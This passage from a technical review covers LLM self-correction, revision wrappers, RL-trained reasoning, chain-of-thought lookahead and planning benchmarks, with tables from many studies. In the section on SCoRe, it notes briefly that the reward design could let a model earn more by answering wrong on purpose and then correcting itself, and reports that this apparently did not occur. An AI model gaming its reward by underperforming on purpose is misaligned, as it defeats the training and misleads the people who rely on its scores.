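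1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second prompt shows it the draft and asks for specific criticism.
3. A third prompt shows it the draft and the criticism and asks for a revision.

The second and third steps repeat until the model finds nothing to fix or reaches the maximum number of rounds. People write the prompts and can include the kinds of error to look for. But the model gets no new information about the problem after the first draft, and it makes every judgement about that draft itself.

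Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in the same year, suits tasks that an agent can attempt more than once. After an attempt, the agent receives outside information about the outcome, such as a failed software test. It writes a short lesson about what went wrong, then starts again with the lesson in its prompt.

Suppose that in the earlier Blocksworld problem, where B has to go onto C before A goes onto B, the model stacks A on B first and then illegally tries to pick up B. With Self-Refine, the model has to notice the mistake by reading its own plan. With Reflexion, a program runs the plan and reports only that it failed, so the model still has to guess the cause. It might then write "put B on C before moving A" as the lesson and try again.

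The wrapper also uses the outcome signal to stop once a plan succeeds, so the model never revises a plan that works. A loop that simply retried until it succeeded would have the same advantage, so the lessons should be compared with fresh attempts, as Stechly and colleagues did for feedback on plans.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

Revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let a be the accuracy before revision, b the share of right answers that revision spoils and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

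new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Suppose revision makes 5% of correct answers wrong (b = 0.05) and corrects 15% of wrong ones (c = 0.15). A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 55%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 79%, because it loses 4 points and gains only 3. The break-even accuracy is a = c/(b + c), or 75% here. If the two rates stayed the same, further rounds would bring any other starting accuracy closer to 75%. Miranda's two-state model of recovery from errors has the same long-run formula.

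In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) split the rates at which a model repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones into two parts each. To repair a wrong answer, the model must decide to revise it and then find the right one. To spoil a right answer, it must decide to revise it, which is a false alarm, and then change it to a wrong one. Even a few false alarms can make an accurate model worse, because it has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. At 95% accuracy, a model that repairs 30% of its errors becomes less accurate if it spoils more than 1.6% of its right answers. If an outside signal identifies the right answers, the model can leave them unchanged, so revision cannot lower accuracy.

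*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how many wrong answers a single round of revision corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. The table shows the paper's results for Self-Refine on the Game of 24, converted into b and c.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers spoiled (b) | Wrong answers repaired (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 34% | 65% | 33% |
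| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 26% | 63% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 52% | 45% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 87% | 13% | 85% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and GPT-4o changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy still doubled while R1's collapsed, because GPT-4o had few right answers to lose. Comparing only the changes in accuracy would wrongly suggest that GPT-4o was much better at revising.

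Averaged over five tasks, the effect of Self-Refine on accuracy ranged from a drop of 8 points with R1 to a gain of 2 points with GPT-4o. For a version of Reflexion in which the model judged its own attempts, the effect ranged from a drop of 14 points to no change.

Wan and colleagues begin revision by having the model write a general description of the task, including its variables and constraints, rather than criticise its answer. The model then solves the problem again. This raised GPT-4o's average from 34% to 51% and R1's from 69% to 72%. The improvement may have little to do with correcting mistakes, since a good description of the task could also have helped on the first attempt.

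### Feedback from the model and from outside

Jie Huang and colleagues reported the best-known negative result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). When they asked models to find and fix errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback, accuracy tended to fall. They also found that a majority vote could beat self-correction when both used the same number of responses. The models they tested predate today's reasoning models, which often check their work as they go.

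*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 newer models, including many reasoning models, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions that GPT-4.1 used to grade the answers. In one condition, the model received no feedback and decided for itself whether to revise or stop. In the other, the next prompt listed the checklist items that the answer had failed. Each model had up to five turns.

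Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and gained 1.8 points by revising, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 28.7, so even specific feedback is less useful to a small model. The strong models could make nearly any change described in the feedback, but they rarely identified the needed changes on their own.

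However, Lee and colleagues based most of the checklists on a reference answer, so a failed item could reveal part of the solution as well as locate the mistake. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that models can use outside information, but they only weakly support the claim that the models already had the missing content.

The benefit of revision also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to the 2024 AIME mathematics competition by revising them, but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench. An essay that leaves out an important point can still read well, so the omission may be harder to notice than a wrong number that contradicts something in the problem. Law was a partial exception, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made worthwhile gains without feedback.

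### Harder errors in stronger models

Strong models may also have trouble correcting themselves because the errors they still make are hard ones. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the error depth hypothesis. Li gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then asked each to check and correct its wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy before | Errors repaired |
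|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 43 of 148 (29%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 45 of 168 (27%) |

GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its own errors as calculation errors, while DeepSeek classified 77% of its own as faulty logic or misreading the problem. Calculation errors are execution errors, while misreading the problem is closer to a planning error. If the hypothesis is right, revision mainly fixes execution errors.

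The evidence is thin, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, the confidence intervals overlap and nobody checked the models' classifications. Li also tested revision only on wrong answers, which measures how often it repairs them but not how often it spoils right ones. Still, the figures show that a strong model can spoil very few right answers before revision lowers its accuracy. The limit is 1% for DeepSeek, which made five repairs, and almost 14% for GPT-3.5.

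Of its wrong answers, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% as wrong but corrected 29%. Many of those corrections probably came from solving the problem again rather than from finding the mistake, in which case revision worked much like drawing a second sample.

### Unreadable answers

Sometimes revision raises a model's score without changing its answer. The programs that grade benchmarks look for a final answer in a set format and count the response as wrong if they cannot find one. A model may run out of tokens before it states its answer, then state it in the revision. Chen, Qu and Wang separate such cases from real corrections:

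change in accuracy = net gain where both answers were readable + gain from newly readable answers − loss from newly unreadable answers

In one experiment, several models revised their answers with thinking mode off. Revision raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the MMLU exam by 14.5 points, but 13.8 of those points came from answers that had been unreadable before revision. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed a readable answer on most tests. One exception was TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where revision gave Qwen3.5-4B a real gain of about three points. Models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters changed their answers more often, usually for the worse.

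A newly readable answer could still be a real correction. To test this, Chen, Qu and Wang kept the models' existing reasoning and forced them to state an answer in the required format. Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. On the eight tests with the most unreadable answers, this step removed a median of 71% of the gain or loss that readable answers could not explain, and the rest may be real correction.

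In another test, Qwen3.5-4B had given unreadable answers to some GSM8K problems. When the experimenters added "Therefore, my final answer is" and let the model continue, it got 63.5% of those problems right, compared with 19.2% when it did a full revision.

Formatting can also make revision look harmful. Revision seemed to lower Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points when the prompts led to many cut-off responses, but to raise it by 8.0 points with better prompts. Some of the evidence against self-correction may therefore be as unreliable as some of the evidence for it. In Wan and colleagues' tests, for example, o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 fell from 87% to 0% under a method that has the model write a checklist. A formatting failure seems a more likely cause than a loss of arithmetic ability.

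### Revising plans

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested revision on plans for agents that use software tools. It used two settings, one where the model writes a complete plan before acting and one where it sees the actions and results so far and chooses the next one to three actions. The model or a separate critic then reviews the answer, with or without a list of six error types, such as broken constraints and faulty logic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six open models.

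| Method | Complete plan | Next actions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 23 | 71 |
| Self-criticism | 26 | 63 |
| Self-criticism with the error list | 45 | 66 |
| Separate critic | 38 | 75 |
| Separate critic with the error list | 54 | 76 |

Self-criticism helped when most answers were wrong and hurt when most were right, as the accounting identity predicts. In the worst case, it lowered a model's accuracy on the next actions from 60% to 43%. Sun and colleagues suggest that extra reflection can make a model revise steps that were already sound. The separate critic did not lower the average in either setting.

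On complete plans, the error list improved self-criticism much more than an extra round of thinking did. The list is a form of outside guidance because it specifies which errors to check for. The benchmark's judge checks for the same six error types, so part of the gain may come from giving the model the judge's criteria.

The study therefore also had models carry out their plans in two simulated environments. Gemini 3 Pro criticised plans by three other models, which revised them once and then acted on them. On τ²-bench, the share of GPT-4o's plans judged correct rose from 35% to 65.5%, while its average task reward rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The plans improved, but by much less than the judge's verdicts suggest, and with criticism from a stronger model.

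### Proofs at the Mathematical Olympiad

The most impressive results for self-feedback come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants have to write full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model for every step:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for a rigorous proof and tells it to admit when the proof is incomplete.
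2. It reviews its work and tries to improve it.
3. With a different prompt, it acts as a grader and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in the justification.
4. In an optional step, it reviews this list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution using the list, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five checks and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

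The model has no web search, code or other tools, and the procedure runs several times if necessary. The procedure solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the evaluation group MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the best, Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

Requiring a proof to pass all five checks guards against a lenient grader. If each check missed a serious error 30% of the time and the checks were independent, all five would miss it 0.2% of the time. But a correct proof that passes each check 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time, so the rule also adds extra rounds.

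Huang and Yang conclude that the models already had the ability and that the pipeline turned it into rigorous proofs. Extra computation could instead explain the results. Gemini could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per response, which is too few for a typical IMO problem, and it almost always used them all in step 1. Step 2 gave it a second allowance, and the solutions improved noticeably before the grader had found any errors.

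The best-of-32 baseline also used a lot of computation, since 32 attempts at that limit would total about a million thinking tokens. But no attempt could continue from where another had stopped. The pipeline may have succeeded mainly because it let the model work on one proof over many calls. Testing a version in which the model kept working without any criticism would help separate this effect from that of the criticism.

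In early runs, the prompt for Problem 1 suggested induction and the prompt for Problem 2 suggested analytic geometry, so part of the plan came from outside the model. The pipeline later solved both problems without these hints, so Gemini could find the approach itself given more computation. None of the three models solved Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about where a tile could lie.

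MathArena also ran the published code on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% alone, so the pipeline's benefit was not limited to the IMO problems. However, the pipeline again used far more computation than the model alone.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system that took part in the 2026 IMO. It used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of them trained to write proofs. The three versions began with 384 attempts at each problem, and the two trained to write proofs gave 16 verdicts on every proof. If no proof passed all 16, the system revised the best ones using those two versions' criticism, for up to eight rounds. It scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required, and generated about 2.31 billion tokens.

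The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own verifiers had estimated a total of about 32, and a separate panel of models made the same overestimate on the same two problems. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot the models share.

The system kept working after the contest and found a better solution to Problem 6 in its eighth round. Independent mathematicians gave the solution four points out of seven. Long loops can therefore still make progress on a hard problem, though this progress took 610 million more tokens.

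### Revising or sampling again

A wrapper could use the same number of tokens to sample new answers instead of revising existing ones. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, August 2026) compares the two. Its method samples eight solutions and puts each through four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. A vote then chooses among the eight final answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

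| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over eight solutions | 79.0% | 29.4% |
| Vote after revision without criticism | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| Vote after revision with criticism | 81.6% | 58.0% |

Revision also raised Ministral-8B's score from 59.2% to 65.8% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 49.8% to 56.2%.

These comparisons use the same number of solutions but very different amounts of computation. Each revised solution takes 13 calls to the model, one for the first attempt and three in each of the four rounds. The method therefore makes 104 calls per problem, while the ordinary vote makes eight. A vote over roughly 100 fresh solutions would be a fairer comparison, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the methods using equal amounts of computation.

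On problems from the 2024 AIME, increasing the number of samples from two to 32 raised the average number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5. The new samples mostly repeated the same approaches, which is a reason to expect little from a larger vote. But voting can still help if one of the approaches is right and the model only makes mistakes in carrying it out.

Revision raised the small model's score by 28.6 points, and 26.2 of those points remained without the critique. The IMO pipeline lacked this kind of control. On these easier problems, the result suggests that the gain came more from extra computation than from self-criticism. Some of it could also have come from fixing the format of answers, which could be checked by counting how many first answers were unreadable.

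Single revisions were unreliable. For some models, a round of correction made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, though voting across chains reduced the harm. On one geometry problem in the paper, one chain changed its answer from 28°, which was correct, to 112°, but five of the eight chains ended on 28°, so the vote was still right.

The paper presents another of these chains as a successful correction, although the chain's answer stayed at 28° through every revision. The model rebuilt its argument in response to a criticism that referred to a right angle, which is not in the problem as stated.

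### When the problem supplies a test

Some problems contain a test that a wrapper can use. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, describes two systems that solve such puzzles with a refinement loop. The model proposes many candidate rules, in Python in one system and in plain language in the other. The wrapper compares each rule's output with the example pairs and uses the result to guide the next proposals, until a rule gets every example right.

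ARC Prize verified a loop that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The same money would have paid for about 38 ordinary attempts, and a program could also have used the puzzle's example pairs to choose among those. The result therefore does not show how much of the gain came from revising rather than from making more attempts.

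Testing rules against the example pairs avoids one problem with self-criticism, which can discard a correct answer. The correct rule always fits the examples, so a wrapper that keeps any rule that fits will never discard it, and b is zero. The test can still accept a wrong rule that fits every example.

The pairs do not supply the rule, so the model still has to produce it. According to ARC Prize, these loops work only if the underlying model knows enough about the domain. The loops ARC Prize had seen by the end of 2025 were also domain-specific, so people had already decided what form a solution should take and how to test it.

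## Training the search into the model

A wrapper outside the model controls when to check a step, drop an approach or try again. Reasoning models do much of this themselves within one chain of thought. They learn it mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### How a reward for answers produces checking

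The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained directly from a base model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The prompt told the model to write its reasoning before its answer. A program gave separate rewards for a correct answer and for the right format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the code on test cases.

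DeepSeek used GRPO, the algorithm that Karan and Du compared with power sampling. For each question the model writes 16 responses, and each response gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the average reward of the 16) / (the standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training raises the probability of every token in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it in a response with a negative one. Ignoring the format reward, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If only one of the 16 responses is correct, its advantage is 3.9 and each wrong response gets −0.26, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

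Training makes checking more common because responses that include it are more often correct and so earn more reward on average. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one wrong 2% of the time. Then 67% of its solutions are correct without checks, and 82% are correct with checks that repair half of the errors. The model also trains on its own text, including its mistakes, so it gets practice at recovering from them, which teacher forcing does not provide.

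Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and reconsidered earlier steps. In one example, it broke off a derivation with nested square roots and started again from the original equation. The model was using more computation as its reasoning habits improved, so their effects on accuracy are hard to separate. Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

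The model may already have had these habits. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that the base model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. The company concludes that base models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that developing it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation.

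### Training a model to correct itself

DeepSeek left its model to discover revision on its own, whereas *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that trains a model directly to revise its answers. The model answers a problem, is told that there might be an error, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH500, with the last two columns as percentages of all problems.

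| Training | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation did little because the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and the trained model made different ones. The trained model also tended to leave its first answer almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers also produced models that barely changed their first answer, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

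SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer, with a penalty that keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written, so that the model still makes mistakes that it can learn to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is ideally above 1. With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers, and −1 for a right answer followed by a wrong one.

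Correcting a wrong first answer therefore earns more reward than answering correctly twice, so a model could in principle increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH500, where first answers also improved. Revision gained 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage.

Before training, the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 10% of its wrong ones. By the break-even formula, revision would have helped only if its accuracy had been below 24%. SCoRe changed these rates to 2% and 14.5%, which raised the break-even point to 86%. On mathematics, then, the model mostly learned to leave right answers alone. For programming, SCoRe trained a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, which also became better at correcting wrong answers. On HumanEval, it turned 15.2% of all problems from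 wrong to right, compared with 7.9% before training.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with resampling, using 32 solutions per problem for each. Voting among 32 independent samples raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. They trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

### Better odds or new abilities

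GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes, so on one view it mainly raises the odds of solutions that the base model could already produce. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), using pass@k with large values of k. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that training often improved pass@1 but did not widen the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it.

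An invented example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 0.3 probability of solving each of 80% of the problems on a single attempt, and a 0.01 probability for each of the other 20%. Training raises the probability to 0.9 for the first group but lowers it to zero for the second, because the model stops using its rarer approaches.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
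|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 72% |
| 11 | 81% | 80% |
| 256 | 98% | 80% |

The trained model is three times as good as the base model when a user wants only one answer, but the base model could already solve every problem the trained model can.

Power sampling supports this view, since it came close to GRPO on mathematics without any training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) also supports it. Venhoff and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity linked to behaviours such as checking or backtracking, then added these to a base model's activity at suitable moments. In the best case, this closed most of the gap to a reasoning model on mathematics without changing the weights. The reasoning model still determined which behaviour to trigger and when, so the base model had the individual behaviours but not the ability to organise them.

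Large values of k can also overstate the base model's ability, because they count lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right once in 1,000 tries on average but would have a pass@1024 of 64%. Base models give more varied answers than trained ones, so guessing probably raises their scores more. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' successful chains on hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases, so luck does not explain the whole effect.

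The strongest counter-evidence would be problems that a model cannot solve in any practical number of attempts before training but can solve afterwards. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported such cases in *ProRL* (2025), after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. However, the model they started with had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not a plain base model.

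*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new solutions out of sub-tasks the model can already do. Suppose a problem has ten sub-tasks and the base model gets each right 20% of the time. It gets all ten right about once in ten million attempts, so even 1,024 samples would almost certainly fail. If training on the separate sub-tasks raises each to 95%, the model solves the whole problem about 60% of the time. Training has only improved the odds on each sub-task, but the model can now solve whole problems that no realistic amount of sampling would have solved before.

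A model that never solves a hard problem during training gets no reward to learn from, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that some outside structure has to come first. A curriculum can provide that structure, for instance by starting with easier problems. The people who design the curriculum then contribute part of what the model learns, much as the designers of a tree search do when they choose its steps.

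### Lookahead that does not affect the move

A chain of thought that looks like a search may not work like one. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this with four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026). Two players take turns placing a piece in any empty cell of a 4 × 9 grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is less familiar than chess, so models are less likely to play from memory.

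In a tournament of 27 models, every pair played four games, making 1,404 in all. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, provided only summaries of their reasoning, so the researchers analysed the other 14, which gave them 9,696 full chains of thought. They used GPT-5 to convert each chain into a tree of the moves and replies the playing model had considered. For 140 chains that a person had also converted, GPT-5's trees and the person's had an average similarity of 0.956 out of 1.

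Models with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also built larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. But the advantage came from breadth, the number of first moves considered. Once the analysis accounted for breadth, depth did not predict the win rate (p = 0.82). The analysis covered only 14 models, and breadth and depth were correlated, so it could have missed a modest benefit from depth. At their deepest, the models looked an average of 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. An earlier study put human players at four to six, but it inferred depth from the moves people made, so the figures are not directly comparable.

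The researchers then used the tree to try to predict each move. They scored positions with a formula that counts features such as two or three pieces in an open line. A full-tree version scored the final positions in the tree and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best option. A myopic version scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The myopic version predicted moves better for all 13 models that had enough data. When the two versions disagreed and one was right, the myopic version was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times.

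This result depends partly on the scoring formula. Three open pieces in a line already threaten a win on the next turn, so a formula that counts them includes some lookahead. When the researchers used a more general set of features, the myopic version still predicted better. For three models, however, the best fit gave deeper positions some weight, from 0.21 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test for cause and effect, researchers deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose again. They always deleted the paragraphs that stated the final decision.

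| Also deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 2% |
| Everything about the largest rejected option | 0% to 1% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32% to 60% |
| The chosen move's replies and later moves only | 3% to 5% |

The reasoning clearly affected the choice, and the models rarely needed the deeper lines to make the same choice again. However, the remaining paragraphs could include a verdict, such as "this move looks strong", that the model had reached by looking ahead, so the experiment cannot rule out that the deeper lines had already influenced those paragraphs.

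Even so, both kinds of evidence point to a failure unlike those described so far, in which the model writes out its lookahead but makes little use of it. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that attention may be poor at passing values back up a tree spread over a long text. They also note that ignoring distant positions could be sensible if the model often predicts them wrongly. Monte Carlo tree search passes values back in ordinary code, which is one thing a wrapper could still contribute. The study covers only one game and does not cover the models whose reasoning was hidden.

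### Formal planning problems

Reasoning models have improved greatly on standard planning tests. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised in 2026 to add newer models) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in *PlanBench*. The models received each problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning, and had no tools. The validator VAL checked every plan.

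To see whether the models relied on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name with a random string. This makes no difference to a conventional planning program. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
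| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

These results contradict the old claim that language models cannot plan without outside help. Some of the valid plans had hundreds of steps, too many to get right by luck.

Random names prevent a model from relying on memorised wording, but it may still recognise the puzzle. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and two other domains from their rules alone, but it never identified the remaining four. With renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, so recognition was apparently not what kept its score high.

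It is less clear how much search the problems require. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the simple method of putting every block on the table and rebuilding, so its long plans mostly tested execution. The models also did best in domains with repetitive plans. In Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Rovers, which involves planning routes and tasks for exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34.

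In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the shortest plan, rather than any valid one. Gemini 3 Pro had to collect target blocks from many towers and stack them in order. With one target per tower, the shortest plan is just to uncover each target in turn and move it. The model found the shortest plan for some problems with more than 100 targets, including some the researchers had disguised as abstract graphs. LAMA reached its limit at about 25 targets, but it had only 60 seconds per problem.

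Gemini solved about 58% of these problems and found the shortest plan for 21%, although the paper describes its plans as following the optimum almost perfectly. When each tower held two targets, so that the order of moves mattered more, it still solved about 58% but found the shortest plan for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. It could reliably carry out a good general method, but was much worse at adapting that method when the parts of the problem interacted.

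*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in smaller open models. It tested models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action was legal and what it would change, which this report counts as execution. Neither helped much with planning questions, such as whether a goal could be reached at all or which facts had to become true along the way.

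The models also seemed to contain some information they did not use. When asked whether a proposed answer was valid, they were right 50% of the time, while a probe of their internal activity was right 66% of the time. The probe was trained on this task, which may explain part of its advantage.

Newer models still do worse at planning with relationships than at identifying them, as every model in the *MindTopo* (2026) study did on a test about how shapes and spaces connect. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 59.5% on identifying relationships and 49.8% on planning with them.

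### What wrappers still add

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a wrapper in which the model translates a problem into PDDL, a conventional planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back. The table gives success rates on four sets of *PlanBench* problems. One set, Depots, combines stacking crates with moving them by truck, and the last is a version of Logistics with disguised names.

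| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Disguised Logistics | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

The wrapper greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but did not improve Gemini's. Without the wrapper, GPT-5.4 averaged 28%, which is suspiciously low given that the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same problems. GPT-5.4 may have been running with little or no reasoning. If so, the wrapper was compensating for that setting rather than for a missing ability. The scoring was also imprecise, because GPT-5-mini judged the plans, and repeated judgements of the same results differed by up to 12 points.

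An outside planner can also make results worse. On long Sokoban corridors, the wrapper raised GPT-5's success rate from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A planner solves whatever problem it receives, so a mistake in the translation can lead to a wrong answer on a problem the model would have solved by itself.

Wrappers that depend on the model's own judgement seem to add less. Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran models in a software agent that imitated tree search by keeping files of open positions, visited positions and dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use the agent were no more accurate overall than with ordinary chain of thought.

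Such wrappers did not reliably help older models either. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models without long reasoning training, because that training builds in part of what wrappers do. On 40 solvable problems, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%, while a version of Tree of Thoughts lowered it to 42.5%. The tree search lowered success for three of the four models and used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer. Because the sample was small, none of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

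A validator, a program that checks plans, remains useful whatever model writes them, because even a very reliable model can write an invalid plan. In the same study, 89% of the failed plans contained an action that was not legal when the model tried to take it. A validator can catch every such action before anyone carries it out, with almost no computation. The model must then find a legal alternative, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues do not establish how often it would.

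## When training never produced the plan

A validator can reject an illegal plan, but the model must still propose a better one. If training never taught the model how to choose the steps, it can only guess again. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to show that ordinary training can fail to teach this, even when the problem has a very simple solution.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph has several arms of equal length that meet only at a start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the links between nodes, along with the start and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the nodes along that arm, from the start to the goal. The nodes' names are random numbers that change with every graph, so they contain no clues.

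Here is a small graph with three arms, in which the start is 7 and the goal is 18:

9→18, 7→3, 12→4, 40→22, 7→25, 4→31, 7→12, 25→9, 3→40

The answer is 7, 25, 9, 18. It is easiest to find by working backwards from 18. The only link into 18 comes from 9, and the only link into 9 comes from 25, which is next to the start. But the model has to write the path forwards. As *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out, the model must already have found the goal's arm and traced it back before it can write the first node after the start. Only this step needs lookahead, because each later node has a single link leading out of it.

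### How the first choice loses its training signal

With teacher forcing, the graph above gives the model three predictions to learn from.

| Correct nodes so far | Next node | How the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
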